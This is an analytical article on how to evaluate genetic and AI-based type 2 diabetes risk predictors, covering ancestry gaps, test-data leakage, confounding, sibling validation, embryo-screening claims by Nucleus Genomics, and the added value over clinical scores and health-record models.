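| Neither overweight nor obese | 1.89 | 0.67 |
| Overweight | 1.96 | 0.68 |
| Obese | 1.76 | 0.66 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but even a trivial difference can be in a sample of nearly 900,000 people. The difference for hypertension is too small to matter in practice. The abstract describes the score as better in people who are "not obese or overweight", but the overweight group had the highest odds ratio, so the contrast is between people with obesity and everyone else. Ancestry made a larger difference than any of these characteristics. In the team's comparison of the four scores, the odds ratio was only 1.45 in people who identified as African American or Black, which implies an AUC of about 0.60.

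Results for smoking and exercise varied between populations. The score also seemed stronger in people who took statins, but people with diabetes are more likely to take these drugs, which makes that result hard to interpret.

### Changes in effect and changes in the sample

Guo and colleagues suggest that genes matter relatively less in older people because harmful habits and surroundings have had longer to act. That would be a real change in the score's effect, but an odds ratio can also fall simply because a disease becomes more common.

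Geneticists often model a disease by assuming that everyone has a liability, a total of genetic and other risks that follows a bell curve, and that people above a threshold become ill. Under this model, a score with the same effect on liability can have different odds ratios depending on how common the disease is. Suppose a score explains 10% of the variation in liability. If 5% of people have diabetes, moving from an average score to one SD above average raises the risk from 4.1% to 8.1%, an odds ratio of 2.03. If 25% have diabetes, the same move raises the risk from 24% to 35%, an odds ratio of 1.74.

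Diabetes is more common in older people and in people with obesity, and this higher baseline risk could explain much of the age and weight differences that Guo and colleagues found. It would not explain the difference between the sexes, since diabetes is, if anything, more common in men. Whatever the cause, the score would still rank older people slightly less accurately. But if its effect on liability is the same at every age, developers need only a model that uses the right baseline risk, rather than new weights for each age group.

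An apparent difference between the sexes can also arise because the men and women sampled differ in ancestry. The study included the Million Veteran Program, whose participants are mostly men, and the Women's Health Initiative, which recruited only women. Suppose a score has an odds ratio of 2.0 in Europeans and 1.45 in African Americans, regardless of sex. If 80% of the men and 50% of the women are European, and the rest are African American, averaging the effects on the log scale gives 1.88 for men and 1.70 for women, close to the figures Guo and colleagues reported.

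The researchers also found differences by age, sex and weight within individual populations, so the mix of ancestries cannot fully explain them. Differences between veterans and other participants could still contribute, as could differences in how often doctors test men and women for diabetes. The study also mixed new and existing cases, so someone who lost weight after a diagnosis may be in the wrong weight group for the period when the disease developed.

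Pooled figures can be misleading. In All of Us, people with diabetes in the top tenth of scores were diagnosed 8.9 years earlier on average than those in the bottom tenth. Within groups, the gap was 2.5 years for white participants, 3.8 for Black, 4.9 for Hispanic and 10.2 for Asian participants. Relatively few participants are Asian, so a weighted average of the four gaps would be far below 8.9 years. The pooled figure probably also includes differences between the groups, since Black and Hispanic participants tended to develop diabetes younger.

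To separate these explanations, an analyst can compare men and women of the same ancestry, age and weight within one cohort, using one definition of diabetes. A difference that remains and recurs in another cohort is more likely to be a real change in effect.

### What this means for testing AI systems

The diabetes scores show that diverse training data is not enough evidence for a developer to claim that a model works for everyone. Training on five ancestry groups greatly improved D-PRISM's predictions over matched scores for the three groups with small GWAS. But most of that improvement came from the European data, and a large gap remained for people of African ancestry. *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that better transfer across ancestries does not guarantee reliable diabetes predictions in subgroups.

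Neural networks have a similar problem because training usually reduces the average error over all participants. If 68% of them are European and 4% are South Asian, as in the D-PRISM GWAS pool, the same improvement per person lowers that average 17 times as much when it benefits Europeans as when it benefits South Asians. Multi-ancestry training did help PRSformer generalise, but a developer still has to show how much it helped each group.

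AI systems could have an advantage in accounting for people's circumstances, because a network that receives age and weight along with genotypes can learn that a genetic effect is weaker in some people. An ordinary regression with interaction terms can also learn this, so it is a fair comparison.

A pooled result can hide a group for which the system fails completely. Suppose the AUC is 0.73 in a group that makes up 90% of test participants and 0.50, no better than guessing, in the other 10%. If diabetes is equally common in both groups and their non-cases have similar predictions, the overall AUC is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.50, or about 0.71, a drop few people would notice. When diabetes rates differ between groups, the pooled AUC can even rise because the model has learned to use ancestry as a shortcut.

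Reporting each group separately helps only if the groups are large enough. With 30 cases and 270 non-cases, an AUC of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.76, which is consistent with either a nearly useless system or a good one. Ge and colleagues had only 557 East Asian participants in eMERGE, so they tested accuracy for that group in the Taiwan Biobank instead. When a group is too small, auditors should likewise find another cohort or state that there is no adequate evidence of the system's accuracy for that group.

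Auditors should also sort test participants by genetic distance from the training data, divide them into groups of equal size, and measure the AUC and incremental AUC in each. This method includes people who fit no ancestry group, and it can reveal a decline in accuracy within an ancestry group whose average looks acceptable. To calculate the distance, an outside auditor needs the principal components and the centre of the training data, which the developer can supply without releasing anyone's genome.

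For a model trained on several ancestries, the centre of the training data may fall between clusters, where there are few or no participants. Distance to the nearest large cluster of training participants may then be a better measure, although the studies of distance described here did not test it. Ding and colleagues found that, within ancestry groups, genetic relatedness to the training participants predicted accuracy better than distance did. Calculating relatedness requires individual genotypes, which outsiders usually lack but the developer of a network trained on genotypes has.

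### Whether group labels mislead

Critics object that testing by group gives arbitrary categories a scientific appearance. The categories do vary between studies. Guo and colleagues grouped people by self-reported race or ethnicity, which they stress is not a proxy for genetic ancestry, and combined East and South Asians. D-PRISM mostly used genetic similarity and separated the two Asian groups. Even a consistent label can cover very different people. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that a single accuracy figure for African Americans overstates accuracy for those with a high proportion of African ancestry. An accuracy figure that is correct for the group as a whole could therefore falsely reassure a patient.

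These are good reasons not to rely on labels alone, but removing them would make some failures harder to find. Genetic distance reduces ancestry to one number, and accuracy does not always fall as that number rises. In Wang and colleagues' 2020 study, the cholesterol score was more accurate in East Asian and African ancestry participants than in South Asians, who are genetically closer to Europeans, because of the single variant with a large effect. Genetic distance also does not measure poverty or access to doctors, which can differ between communities and affect both who develops diabetes and who is diagnosed.

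Using both kinds of test makes the results easier to interpret. If predictions are similarly accurate for people with different labels at the same distance, the developer can report how accuracy changes with distance and has less need for group averages. If predictions are less accurate for one group than for others at the same distance, something else is probably involved, such as a variant missing from the training data or undiagnosed diabetes. The developer should investigate before offering the system to that group.

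## Independent test data and confounding

A predictor can do well in a test without being able to estimate risk from a person's DNA. One cause is leakage, where information about the people in the test reached the model during training or tuning, so the measured accuracy doesn't hold for anyone else. Another is confounding, where the model relies on something that accompanies a genotype, such as a community's poverty, rather than the genotype's own effects. A confounded model can be just as accurate in new people from the same population, so testing on new people exposes leakage but not confounding.

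### When test participants were in the GWAS

Every GWAS weight contains some noise, and each participant's own diagnosis contributes to it. If researchers then score that participant, these contributions add up across thousands of variants and push the score towards the diagnosis. Suppose a trait has no genetic basis at all. A score built from M independent variants in a GWAS of N people will still appear to explain roughly this share of the variation among the people who took part:

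R² = M / (M + N)

With 60,000 variants and 250,000 participants, that is 19%. In anyone else, the score explains nothing.

Choi, Mak and colleagues (2023), in *EraSOR*, measured the effect of overlap between the GWAS and the test sample by simulating traits for real UK Biobank participants. They used a GWAS of 250,000 people, a test sample of 5,000 and a trait with no genetic basis. The score had a statistically significant association with the trait in 16% of simulations when 250 of the test participants had also been in the GWAS, and in 90% when 500 had. For uncommon diseases, overlapping cases biased the results far more than overlapping controls, because each case has more influence on the weights. In their test of a real cholesterol score in UK Biobank, R² was 0.102 when the GWAS left out UK Biobank and 0.205 when the GWAS included it.

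Even a small overlap between the GWAS sample and the test sample can inflate a score's measured accuracy. In *Addressing overfitting bias due to sample overlap in polygenic risk scoring*, Jeong, Shivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested an Alzheimer's score from a consortium of 63,926 people, 327 of whom were also in a widely used test cohort. The AUC was 0.915 in those 327 people and 0.726 in 713 others from the same cohort. The two groups might differ in other ways, but when the researchers removed the 327 people's contribution from the weights, the AUC in that group fell to between 0.667 and 0.712, depending on the method. Their UK Biobank simulation for heart disease is harder to interpret. The AUC rose from 0.785 without overlap to as much as 0.93 with it, but the corrected scores averaged only 0.579, so the 0.785 may not reflect the genetic score alone.

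Diabetes research has the same problem. An East Asian consortium's GWAS of 433,540 people includes 93,691 from a Korean study that researchers also use for testing, so no Korean participants are left outside the GWAS. Jeong and colleagues checked for overfitting in one cohort of the Korean study by removing every variant that showed even modest evidence of association. A score built from the remaining variants should predict almost nothing, but its AUC was above 0.7. After they subtracted that cohort's contribution from the GWAS results, the AUC was about 0.5.

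The subtraction reverses the way consortia combine cohorts, which is to weight each estimate by 1/(standard error)²:

remaining effect = (b_all/s²_all − b_cohort/s²_cohort) / (1/s²_all − 1/s²_cohort)

If the consortium's effect for a variant is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02, and the test cohort's own effect is 0.16 with a standard error of 0.04, the effect without that cohort is 0.08. If researchers can identify the overlapping people, they can also drop them from the test. *Methods for modeling gene-environment interplay using polygenic risk scores* cites evidence that this works at least as well as statistical adjustment. But *Overestimated prediction using polygenic prediction derived from summary statistics* points out that researchers with only summary tables cannot look for duplicates. Its check of several genetic datasets found many people who appeared in more than one.

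A neural network has no equivalent formula, because simple arithmetic cannot remove a person's contribution from its trained weights. Either the developer has to retrain the network without the test participants, or the auditor has to find people whose data were not used to train it.

### Relatives, tuning and shared biobanks

Test data isn't independent if it includes relatives of people in the training data, even after duplicates are removed. Siblings share DNA and usually a childhood home, so training a model on one gives it partial information about the other. Choi and colleagues simulated a trait with no genetic basis, with shared environment accounting for 30% of its variation. When 30% of the test participants had a parent, child or sibling in the GWAS, the score was falsely significant every time.

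Orchid, a company that screens embryos, avoided this when it tested its diabetes score. It trained the score on 276,471 white British participants in UK Biobank who had no relatives there as close as third degree (first cousins, for example). It tested the score on 58,808 participants who did have such relatives, taking one from each family, so nobody in the test group was that closely related to anyone in the training group. Both groups still came from the same biobank, with the same recruitment and medical coding.

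Tuning a model on the test data is a subtler form of leakage. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, all with a true AUC of 0.73, on 100 cases and 900 non-cases. If their errors were independent, the best score would be nearly 0.79 on average, by luck alone. But versions of one model make similar errors, and with a correlation of 0.9 between them, the best score would average about 0.75. That false gain of 0.02 is as large as some improvements that papers report for new methods.

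A whole field can make the same mistake. If 50 teams test on All of Us and only the record-breakers publish, some of each record is luck, even if every team kept its own training and test data separate. Published components also carry information from one project to another. The MetaGeno network uses variants from six published scores and was then trained and tested in UK Biobank. If UK Biobank participants contributed to any of those scores, the choice of variants had already used the test participants' diagnoses, and splitting the participants into five parts afterwards couldn't undo that. An auditor has to trace the origin of every input, including variant lists, published weights and pretrained components.

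D-PRISM is a good model for keeping data apart because it used separate people for the GWAS, tuning and validation. When Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues compared their score with earlier ones in All of Us, they left out any score whose developers had used All of Us data. D-PRISM seems to have lost little accuracy by holding cohorts back from the GWAS. A score that used a simpler method on a 16% larger GWAS had an incremental AUC of 0.128 in Europeans, compared with 0.143 for D-PRISM.

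Some tuning and validation samples, however, were different subsets of the same biobank, such as Vanderbilt University's BioVU or BioBank Japan. Testing on different people from the same biobank can give a fair estimate of accuracy there, but it is weak evidence of accuracy in another health system. Validation in All of Us is the stricter test because none of its data were used for tuning.

### A model that knows only which group a person belongs to

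A hypothetical population has two groups of equal size. In group A, 10% of people have diabetes, and in group B, 20% do. The difference is entirely due to group B being poorer. A model that uses only group membership gives everyone in A a risk of 10% and everyone in B a risk of 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 100 | 200 |
| People without diabetes | 900 | 800 |
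| Predicted risk | 10% | 20% |

A randomly chosen case is from B and a randomly chosen non-case is from A with probability 200/300 × 900/1,700, or 0.35, and the model ranks these pairs correctly. Both people come from the same group with probability 0.49, and these pairs are tied, so they count as half. The AUC for the combined groups is 0.35 + 0.245, or about 0.60. Within each group everyone has the same prediction, so the AUC is 0.50.

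This model would pass many of the tests in the earlier sections. It gives the same predictions when rerun, it is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and a new sample from the same population would reproduce the AUC of 0.60. Its predictions are correct as long as the groups' circumstances stay the same, since people in B do have twice the risk, but a doctor could make the same predictions without a genetic test. The model would also assign a 20% risk to someone from B who grew up in comfort, and present that risk as genetic.

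A network that receives whole genotypes can learn this shortcut without being given group labels. Suppose 100 variants have no effect on diabetes, but one allele of each has a frequency of 40% in A and 60% in B. People in A carry 80 of these alleles on average and people in B carry 120, with an SD of about 7 in each group. Counting these alleles therefore assigns more than 99% of people to the right group. Training reinforces any pattern that improves the predictions, including this one. Removing the ancestry label or the principal components from the inputs wouldn't help, because the genotypes contain the same information.

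Weighted sums can be confounded too, although researchers normally adjust each GWAS for principal components. That adjustment corrects for broad differences in ancestry better than for local ones, such as those between regions of a country. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how some early scores picked up variants that were simply more common in well-off groups, or in families who were healthier for social reasons.

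An auditor can detect the shortcut by measuring the AUC within each group. The auditor can also include principal components in the comparison model, as D-PRISM did for its incremental AUC. In the example above, the comparison model would already separate A from B, so the network's incremental AUC would be zero.

### Comparing siblings

Testing within groups does not remove differences between families. For instance, parents' alleles may influence how they feed their children, so a child's genotype can predict diabetes partly because it resembles the parents' genotypes. Full siblings have the same parents, and each inherits one of each parent's two alleles at random. If the sibling with the higher score is more likely to develop diabetes, neither ancestry nor the parents' income can explain the difference.

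The usual method, as Orchid describes it for measured traits, relates the difference in outcome to the difference in score:

outcome₁ − outcome₂ = b × (score₁ − score₂) + error

The auditor compares b with the effect of the same score in unrelated people. If b is half as large, about half of the apparent effect came from something other than the person's own alleles. For a disease, the auditor can take pairs in which only one sibling is affected and count how often that sibling has the higher prediction. The model that uses only group membership would do no better than chance.

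Raw accuracy can't be compared fairly between siblings and unrelated people, because the variance between siblings' scores is only about half as large. If scores are normally distributed and the odds ratio is 2.36 per SD, a random case scores higher than a random non-case 73% of the time. When the two are siblings, the figure falls to about 67%, even without confounding.

| Test sample | Exposes leakage? | Exposes group membership as a shortcut? | Exposes family environment? |
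|---|---|---|---|
| New unrelated people, pooled | Yes | No | No |
| New unrelated people, within each group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Siblings, neither of them in the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Siblings who were in the training data | No | Not reliably | Not reliably |

For diseases, results so far are reassuring. *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* (2020) tested 26 scores on tens of thousands of siblings in UK Biobank and found that they typically kept most of their predictive power. Orchid notes that scores for education lose much of their effect within families, while those for height and body mass index lose little. These results are for weighted sums, so a neural network trained on genotypes needs its own sibling test.

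### Embryo selection and Nucleus Origin

Couples who choose between embryos are choosing between potential siblings, who would grow up in the same home with the same parents. A predictor that relies on confounding therefore cannot help them choose, and it could mislead them. If the parents came from groups A and B and one of them was of mixed descent, a network that had learned the shortcut would rank embryos higher for inheriting more DNA from A, even though they would all face the same circumstances.

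Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, sells this kind of screening in the United States, but the United Kingdom, Germany and France have banned it, according to Live Science (2026). In October 2025 the company released nine models under the name Origin. Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos* (2025) lists type 2 diabetes among the diseases they cover. The company's press release, *Genomics Goes Public*, calls them the first open-weight AI models for IVF. According to the release, a couple with five embryos can expect to cut a child's risk of common diseases, including diabetes, by more than half.

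The supporting evidence is in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, a 2025 preprint by Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, including the company's founder, Kian Sadeghi. It describes the predictors as polygenic risk scores built from GWAS of about 1.5 million people. If they are ordinary weighted sums, they are not AI genomic predictors in the sense used here, regardless of how the press release describes them.

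For type 2 diabetes, the score explained 22.9% of the variation in liability, the total of genetic and other risks, which follows a bell curve. That is high but plausible. D-PRISM's odds ratio in Europeans corresponds to 17% to 21%, depending on how common diabetes is in the cohort. The competing company Herasight reached 21% in *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, a preprint by Moore, Davidson and colleagues (2025).

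Cordogan and colleagues also tested the scores on 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families. For eight of the nine diseases, the scores predicted about as well within families as in the population. This is the right kind of test for embryo selection, provided that none of those siblings contributed to the GWAS.

### From accuracy to risk reduction

Nobody has observed the promised reduction, since children born after this screening will not reach the usual age for type 2 diabetes for decades. The figure comes from a model. In a simple version, the score explains a share r² of the variation in liability in the population, and half as much among one couple's embryos. The lowest of five random values from a bell curve is on average 1.16 SD below the mean, so choosing the embryo with the lowest score reduces expected liability by

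1.16 × √(r²/2)

With an r² of 0.229, the reduction is 0.39 SD. The table converts this into risk, with the relative reduction in brackets. All reductions are measured against a random choice among the same embryos.

| Liability explained by the score | Baseline risk 10% | Baseline risk 20% | Baseline risk 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0% (30%) | 15.1% (25%) | 33.0% (18%) |
| 10% | 5.9% (41%) | 13.2% (34%) | 30.1% (25%) |
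| 22.9% | 4.2% (58%) | 10.1% (50%) | 25.2% (37%) |

A more accurate score increases both the relative and the absolute reduction in risk. A higher baseline risk lowers the relative reduction but raises the absolute one. With the best score, a couple whose children face a 10% risk gets a relative reduction of 58% and an absolute reduction of 5.8 percentage points. At a baseline of 40%, the relative reduction is 37% and the absolute reduction is 14.8 points. For a disease that affects 1% of people, a score of the same accuracy would cut the risk by 75%, or 0.75 points. An advertisement that quotes only relative reductions will therefore look most impressive for rare diseases, where the absolute reduction is smallest.

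On these assumptions, a reduction of more than half is achievable for diabetes if the baseline lifetime risk is below about 20%. The press release's claim is still broader than the evidence. Cordogan and colleagues' modelling gave reductions of 27% to 67% depending on the disease, and only for couples of European ancestry with five embryos that had the normal number of chromosomes. They report that the scores kept "significant statistical power" in other groups, but a score can be statistically significant but weak. If the diabetes score lost three quarters of its accuracy in people of African ancestry, as the scores in Wang and colleagues' 2020 study did on average, it would explain just under 6% of liability, and the relative reduction from a 10% baseline would be about 32%.

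The benefit also depends on how parents use the scores, as Lencz points out in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*. If a couple only rejects the embryo with the highest diabetes score and picks at random from the other four, the modeled risk falls from 10% to about 8.0% instead of to 4.2%. Couples who also want low risks of Alzheimer's and cancer will usually have to compromise on diabetes. If the chosen embryo does not lead to a birth, they must use one with a higher score.

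### Criticism and the company's reply

Critics have objected to both the science and the advertising. The Niche's *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025), a post on a stem cell researcher's blog, quotes the argument that companies will greatly overstate risk reductions unless they validate their scores within families. The sibling results largely answer this objection for most of the nine diseases, though the company produced them itself.

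Medical geneticist Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, raised a broader objection in NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. She said current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic scores for embryos. She also worries that parents who select for one trait may unknowingly select for a disease. Sibling tests of nine diseases can't rule out this risk for all other diseases.

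In September 2026, the US advertising watchdog NAD found that marketing for the company's Nucleus IVF+ overstated the service's accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). The finding covers advertising for the whole service, so it does not establish how accurate the diabetes score is.

Nucleus said it would appeal. Companies in the field told NPR that their estimates are state-of-the-art and carefully validated, and that people condemned early genetic testing and IVF too. Sadeghi defends Origin mainly by pointing to its openness. In the press release he complained that the field had been "shrouded in secrecy", and he told Axios that anyone in the research community can use the models and build on them.

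Openness lets outsiders check whether a prediction is accurate. A research team using a biobank that contributed no data to the GWAS could compute the diabetes score for pairs of siblings, one with the disease and one without. If the score explains 22.9% of liability and all of that is a direct genetic effect, the affected sibling should have the higher score in roughly 70% of pairs.

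## Added value over ordinary clinical information

A genetic prediction can be accurate, well calibrated and free of confounding and still add little to what a doctor already knows. Many diabetes variants raise risk by increasing weight or reducing insulin production, and both effects eventually show up in ordinary measurements. Someone whose variants limit insulin production may have normal blood sugar at 25, when the risk is detectable only from DNA. By 55 their blood sugar may have risen, and a glucose test then captures the combined effect of those variants, diet, age and other factors. Family history also overlaps with a PRS, because relatives share variants.

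### Concordance, reclassification and net benefit

Studies that follow people over time usually measure discrimination with the concordance index. Suppose one person develops diabetes in year three, when another is still free of it. The pair is concordant if the first person had the higher predicted risk. The index is the share of such pairs that are concordant, and it is on the same scale as AUC. Analysts exclude pairs in which one person dropped out before the other's diagnosis, because nobody knows who would have developed diabetes first.

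Reclassification counts the people who cross a cutoff when a PRS joins the model. Ideally, future cases move above it and everyone else moves below it. The net reclassification index adds up the two groups:

(share of cases moving up − share moving down) + (share of non-cases moving down − share moving up)

The two halves have different denominators, so if 2% of people develop diabetes, 1% of the non-cases is 49 times as many people as 1% of the cases.

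Net benefit counts people instead, and sets false alarms against detected cases:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

Here N is the number of people and p is the cutoff. A clinic that acts at a risk of 10% accepts nine false alarms for each future case, so each false alarm counts for one ninth of a case.

Reclassification can make a miscalibrated model look better than a correct one. In an invented group of 1,000 people, 600 have a true risk of 3%, 300 have 12% and 100 have 30%. One model predicts these risks correctly, and the other predicts twice the true risk for everyone. The clinic's cutoff is 20%.

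| | Correct risks | Doubled risks |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 100 | 400 |
| Cases flagged, out of 84 | 30 | 66 |
| Non-cases flagged, out of 916 | 70 | 334 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 people | 12.5 | −17.5 |

Switching to the doubled risks moves up 43% of the cases and 29% of the non-cases, so the net reclassification index is +14 percentage points. But the doubled risks contain no new information, and their net benefit is below zero, so the clinic would do better to flag nobody.

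The error can also be in the old model. If a clinical calculator understates everyone's risk in the test cohort, refitting it with a PRS will also correct the understatement, and that correction will look like a benefit of the PRS. An auditor should therefore recalibrate both models in the same separate group of people before counting who crosses the cutoff.

### D-PRISM against a nine-item clinical score

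Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues compared their PRS with a clinical score in the 17,920 people they followed, 2,074 of whom developed diabetes. The clinical score used age, sex, parental history, BMI, systolic blood pressure, HDL and total cholesterol, triglycerides and random glucose.

| Ancestry group | Concordance, clinical score | Concordance with the PRS added | Hazard ratio per SD of the PRS, adjusted for the clinical score |
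|---|---|---|---|
| African or African American | 0.73 | No improvement reported | 1.28 |
| Admixed American | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.71 |
| European | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.81 |

The hazard ratio of 1.81 is consistent with a gain of only 0.02. If the PRS and the clinical score contribute independently, the bell-curve formula for combining predictors also gives an increase from 0.83 to 0.85. The gain is small because the clinical score already ranks most pairs of Europeans correctly, which leaves few for the PRS to correct.

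The PRS improved prediction least in the African ancestry group, where the clinical score was also weakest. Adding it widened the concordance gap between the European and African ancestry groups from 0.10 to about 0.12. The African ancestry group had only about 2,000 people, so the study could have missed a small gain, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

The PRS separated people with similar glucose readings by risk. People with normal glucose and a PRS in the top third had about the same risk as people with a random glucose of at least 140 mg/dL, a sign of prediabetes, and a PRS in the bottom third. But random glucose depends on when a person last ate, so the PRS would probably have added less to a longer-term average such as HbA1c.

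### How much the doctor already knows

In *Polygenic scores for longitudinal prediction of incident type 2 diabetes*, Mandla, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of clinical information. They followed 14,712 patients of a Boston primary care network for up to 16 years and defined four scenarios. In the first, the clinic knows only a patient's age and sex. The second adds BMI, blood pressure and family history, the third adds random glucose, and the fourth adds cholesterol and triglycerides.

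Adding the PRS raised the concordance index by 0.065 when the comparison model contained only age and sex, and by 0.01 when it contained the full set of clinical data. The hazard ratio per SD fell much less between the two models, from 1.76 to 1.48. A developer could truthfully quote either gain for the same score, so developers who claim added value need to state which clinical information the comparison model contained.

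The starting model matters just as much in the United Kingdom, where guidelines recommend the QDiabetes calculator. Its basic version needs no blood sample, and another version adds HbA1c. Ritchie, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated clinical risk prediction of type 2 diabetes*, tested what a PRS adds to each version. Their "metaPRS" combines 44 scores, ten built from studies of diabetes and 34 from studies of its risk factors. They tested it in 190,293 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry, of whom 4,064 developed diabetes within ten years.

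Alongside age and sex, the metaPRS had a concordance of 0.716, better than family history (0.687) but worse than BMI (0.780) or HbA1c (0.826). Adding it to the basic QDiabetes score raised concordance from 0.808 to 0.824, and adding it to the HbA1c version raised it from 0.866 to 0.871. Without the PRS, the HbA1c version was 0.058 above the basic one, so the blood test added more than three times as much to the basic score as the PRS did.

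Ritchie and colleagues also reported reclassification. At a 10% cutoff, adding the metaPRS to the basic score moved 11.5% of future cases up and 3.5% down, a net gain of 8.0%. Among non-cases, a net 3.0% moved up. This amounts to 326 more cases identified and roughly 5,600 more false alarms, although the net reclassification index of about +5 percentage points looks like a clear improvement.

When a new model adds people to the flagged group, net benefit rises only if the share of them who develop diabetes is higher than the risk cutoff for flagging.

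| Decision | Cutoff | Net extra people flagged | Future cases among them | Share who developed diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a blood test | 5.6% | 2,342 | 121 | 5.2% |
| Label as high risk, basic score | 10% | About 5,900 | 326 | 5.5% |
| Label as high risk, after screening and HbA1c | 14.3% | 2,819 | 261 | 9.3% |

The share is below the cutoff in every row, so on these counts the metaPRS slightly reduced net benefit. But the counts are probably too low, because doctors diagnose most type 2 diabetes in general practice and the researchers could identify new cases only from hospital and death records. The same problem appears with the unmodified calculator, which gave 75,153 people a risk above 5.6%, although only 4.5% of them had a recorded diagnosis within ten years. If the records missed about half of all cases, the metaPRS would not have reduced net benefit at any of the three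 cutoffs. The good health of UK Biobank's volunteers lowers the counts further.

Ritchie and colleagues describe the improvement as modest, which seems fair. At the first step, the metaPRS increased the share of future cases who would be offered a blood test from 84% to 87%, while the number of tests per case stayed at about 22. At the last step, the number of people labelled high risk per future case rose from 5.6 to 6.3. The paper calls this ratio the "number needed to treat", which in a trial means the number of people treated to prevent one case. Nobody was treated here, so the ratio measures only how concentrated future cases were among the people labelled high risk.

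### Young or lean people

Supporters of the diabetes PRS mostly recommend it for people whom doctors wouldn't otherwise test. Mandla and colleagues found somewhat stronger genetic effects in two such groups, younger and leaner patients. The hazard ratio per SD was 1.88 in patients under 40 and 1.74 in older patients. It was 1.78 below a BMI of 27.5 and 1.65 above it. Patients under 40 in the top third of the PRS had a median estimated risk of 10.1% over the follow-up period, compared with 7.2% for older patients in the bottom third.

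A rough calculation suggests that a clinic could act on this. Suppose 10,000 adults under 40 have an average ten-year risk of 2%, and the hazard ratio per SD is 1.88. The 500 people with the highest scores would then have an average risk of about 6.2%, enough to qualify for a blood test under the 5.6% cutoff. About 31 of them would develop diabetes, or one for every 16 people tested, which is better than the one in 22 in UK Biobank. The clinic would still miss the other 169 cases.

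The Boston study's results are weaker evidence about lean people than they seem, because the BMI cutoff of 27.5 was the median in the study, and people just below it are overweight by the usual definition. The estimated risks are also predictions, not observed frequencies, and they came from models that the researchers fitted and applied to the same patients. In absolute terms, the PRS separated people more when their clinical risk was already high. Between the bottom and top thirds of the PRS, the median estimated risk rose from 3.3% to 10.3% in patients with below-average clinical scores, and from 9.8% to 28.6% in the rest.

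The comparison with age and sex alone is also a little artificial, because a clinic that can take a sample for genotyping can weigh the patient at the same visit and, if the sample is blood, measure HbA1c too. Genotyping 10,000 young adults to find 31 future cases would be hard to justify for diabetes alone. The case is much stronger if the genotypes already exist, for example from a newborn sequencing programme, because computing another score then costs almost nothing. Ritchie and colleagues also argue for screening on the condition that genotypes already exist.

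### AI models that combine health records with a PRS

A model that uses years of medical records has far more clinical information than a nine-item score, so the PRS can add even less to its predictions.

Amar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Genomics into Multimodal EHR Foundation Models*, measured what genetics added to diabetes prediction. The team, from Verily, Nvidia and Google, trained a transformer on the records of about 135,000 All of Us participants to predict the next event in a person's history. One version also received 3,481 polygenic scores for different traits. The model generates ten possible futures for each person. At each step it calculates the chance that the next event is a diabetes diagnosis, and it combines these chances into a total for that future. With chances of 2% and then 3%, for example, the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.9%. The prediction is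 the average of the ten totals.

Adding the scores to a model that used only demographic data raised the AUC for ten-year diabetes risk from 0.707 to 0.732 in 12,009 people who were not in the training data. The researchers then gave the model increasing amounts of medical history for a smaller group, in which 679 people developed diabetes.

| Medical history available | Change in AUC from adding the scores | p-value |
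|---|---|---|
| None | +0.022 | Below 0.005 |
| 6 months | +0.011 | 0.14 |
| 1 year | +0.011 | 0.087 |
| 3 years | −0.002 | 0.70 |

The decline matches the pattern in the Boston patients, but it doesn't prove that genetics is worthless once a doctor has three years of records. The scores were fairly crude, using at most 1,500 genome-wide significant variants per trait. When Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues restricted a diabetes score to significant variants, its incremental AUC in Europeans was 0.090, compared with 0.143 for their full score. Amar and colleagues also excluded everyone with fewer than 100 entries in their records, the people for whom a PRS should be most useful.

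They acknowledge that they did not assess calibration, but their results suggest that the highest predictions were too high. The model with genetic inputs predicted a risk above 50% for some people, but only 43% of them developed diabetes.

23andMe's Next Health Event model, described by German, Shringarpure and colleagues in *Integrating Polygenic Risk Improves Generative Forecasting of Disease Trajectories*, used data from many more people. It combines self-reported histories from 7.2 million customers with BMI, lifestyle answers and 297 polygenic scores to predict which of 129 conditions a person will report next. Among people with an unusually high or low PRS for the condition they reported next, the model's top prediction was correct 34.2% of the time with the scores and 28.2% without them.

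That gain does not carry over to an ordinary patient. The researchers chose these people partly by their outcome, so the test leaves out anyone with a high diabetes score whose next diagnosis was something else. The test also combines all conditions, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores added to diabetes prediction alone. The model's AUC of 0.917 for new diagnoses over five years is also hard to apply to diabetes, because it pools 65 conditions. A model can score well on a pooled AUC partly by assigning higher risks to more common conditions, which doesn't help predict which of two people will develop diabetes.

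The model may also have underused the genetic data. It records each PRS only as "high" for the top 5% of people or "low" for the bottom 5%, with no entry for the other 90%. If a score follows a bell curve, this coding retains only about 43% of its variance. German and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend using the full scores.

ALADYNOULLI, which its developers published in *Nature* in 2026, takes a different approach. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026), it covers 348 diseases and more than 683,000 people from three biobanks. The model summarises each person's history as a changing mixture of 21 "signatures", groups of diseases that tend to occur together. The *Aladynoulli Documentation* describes how genetics enters one version of the model:

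strength of a signature = average + genetic effect + personal deviation

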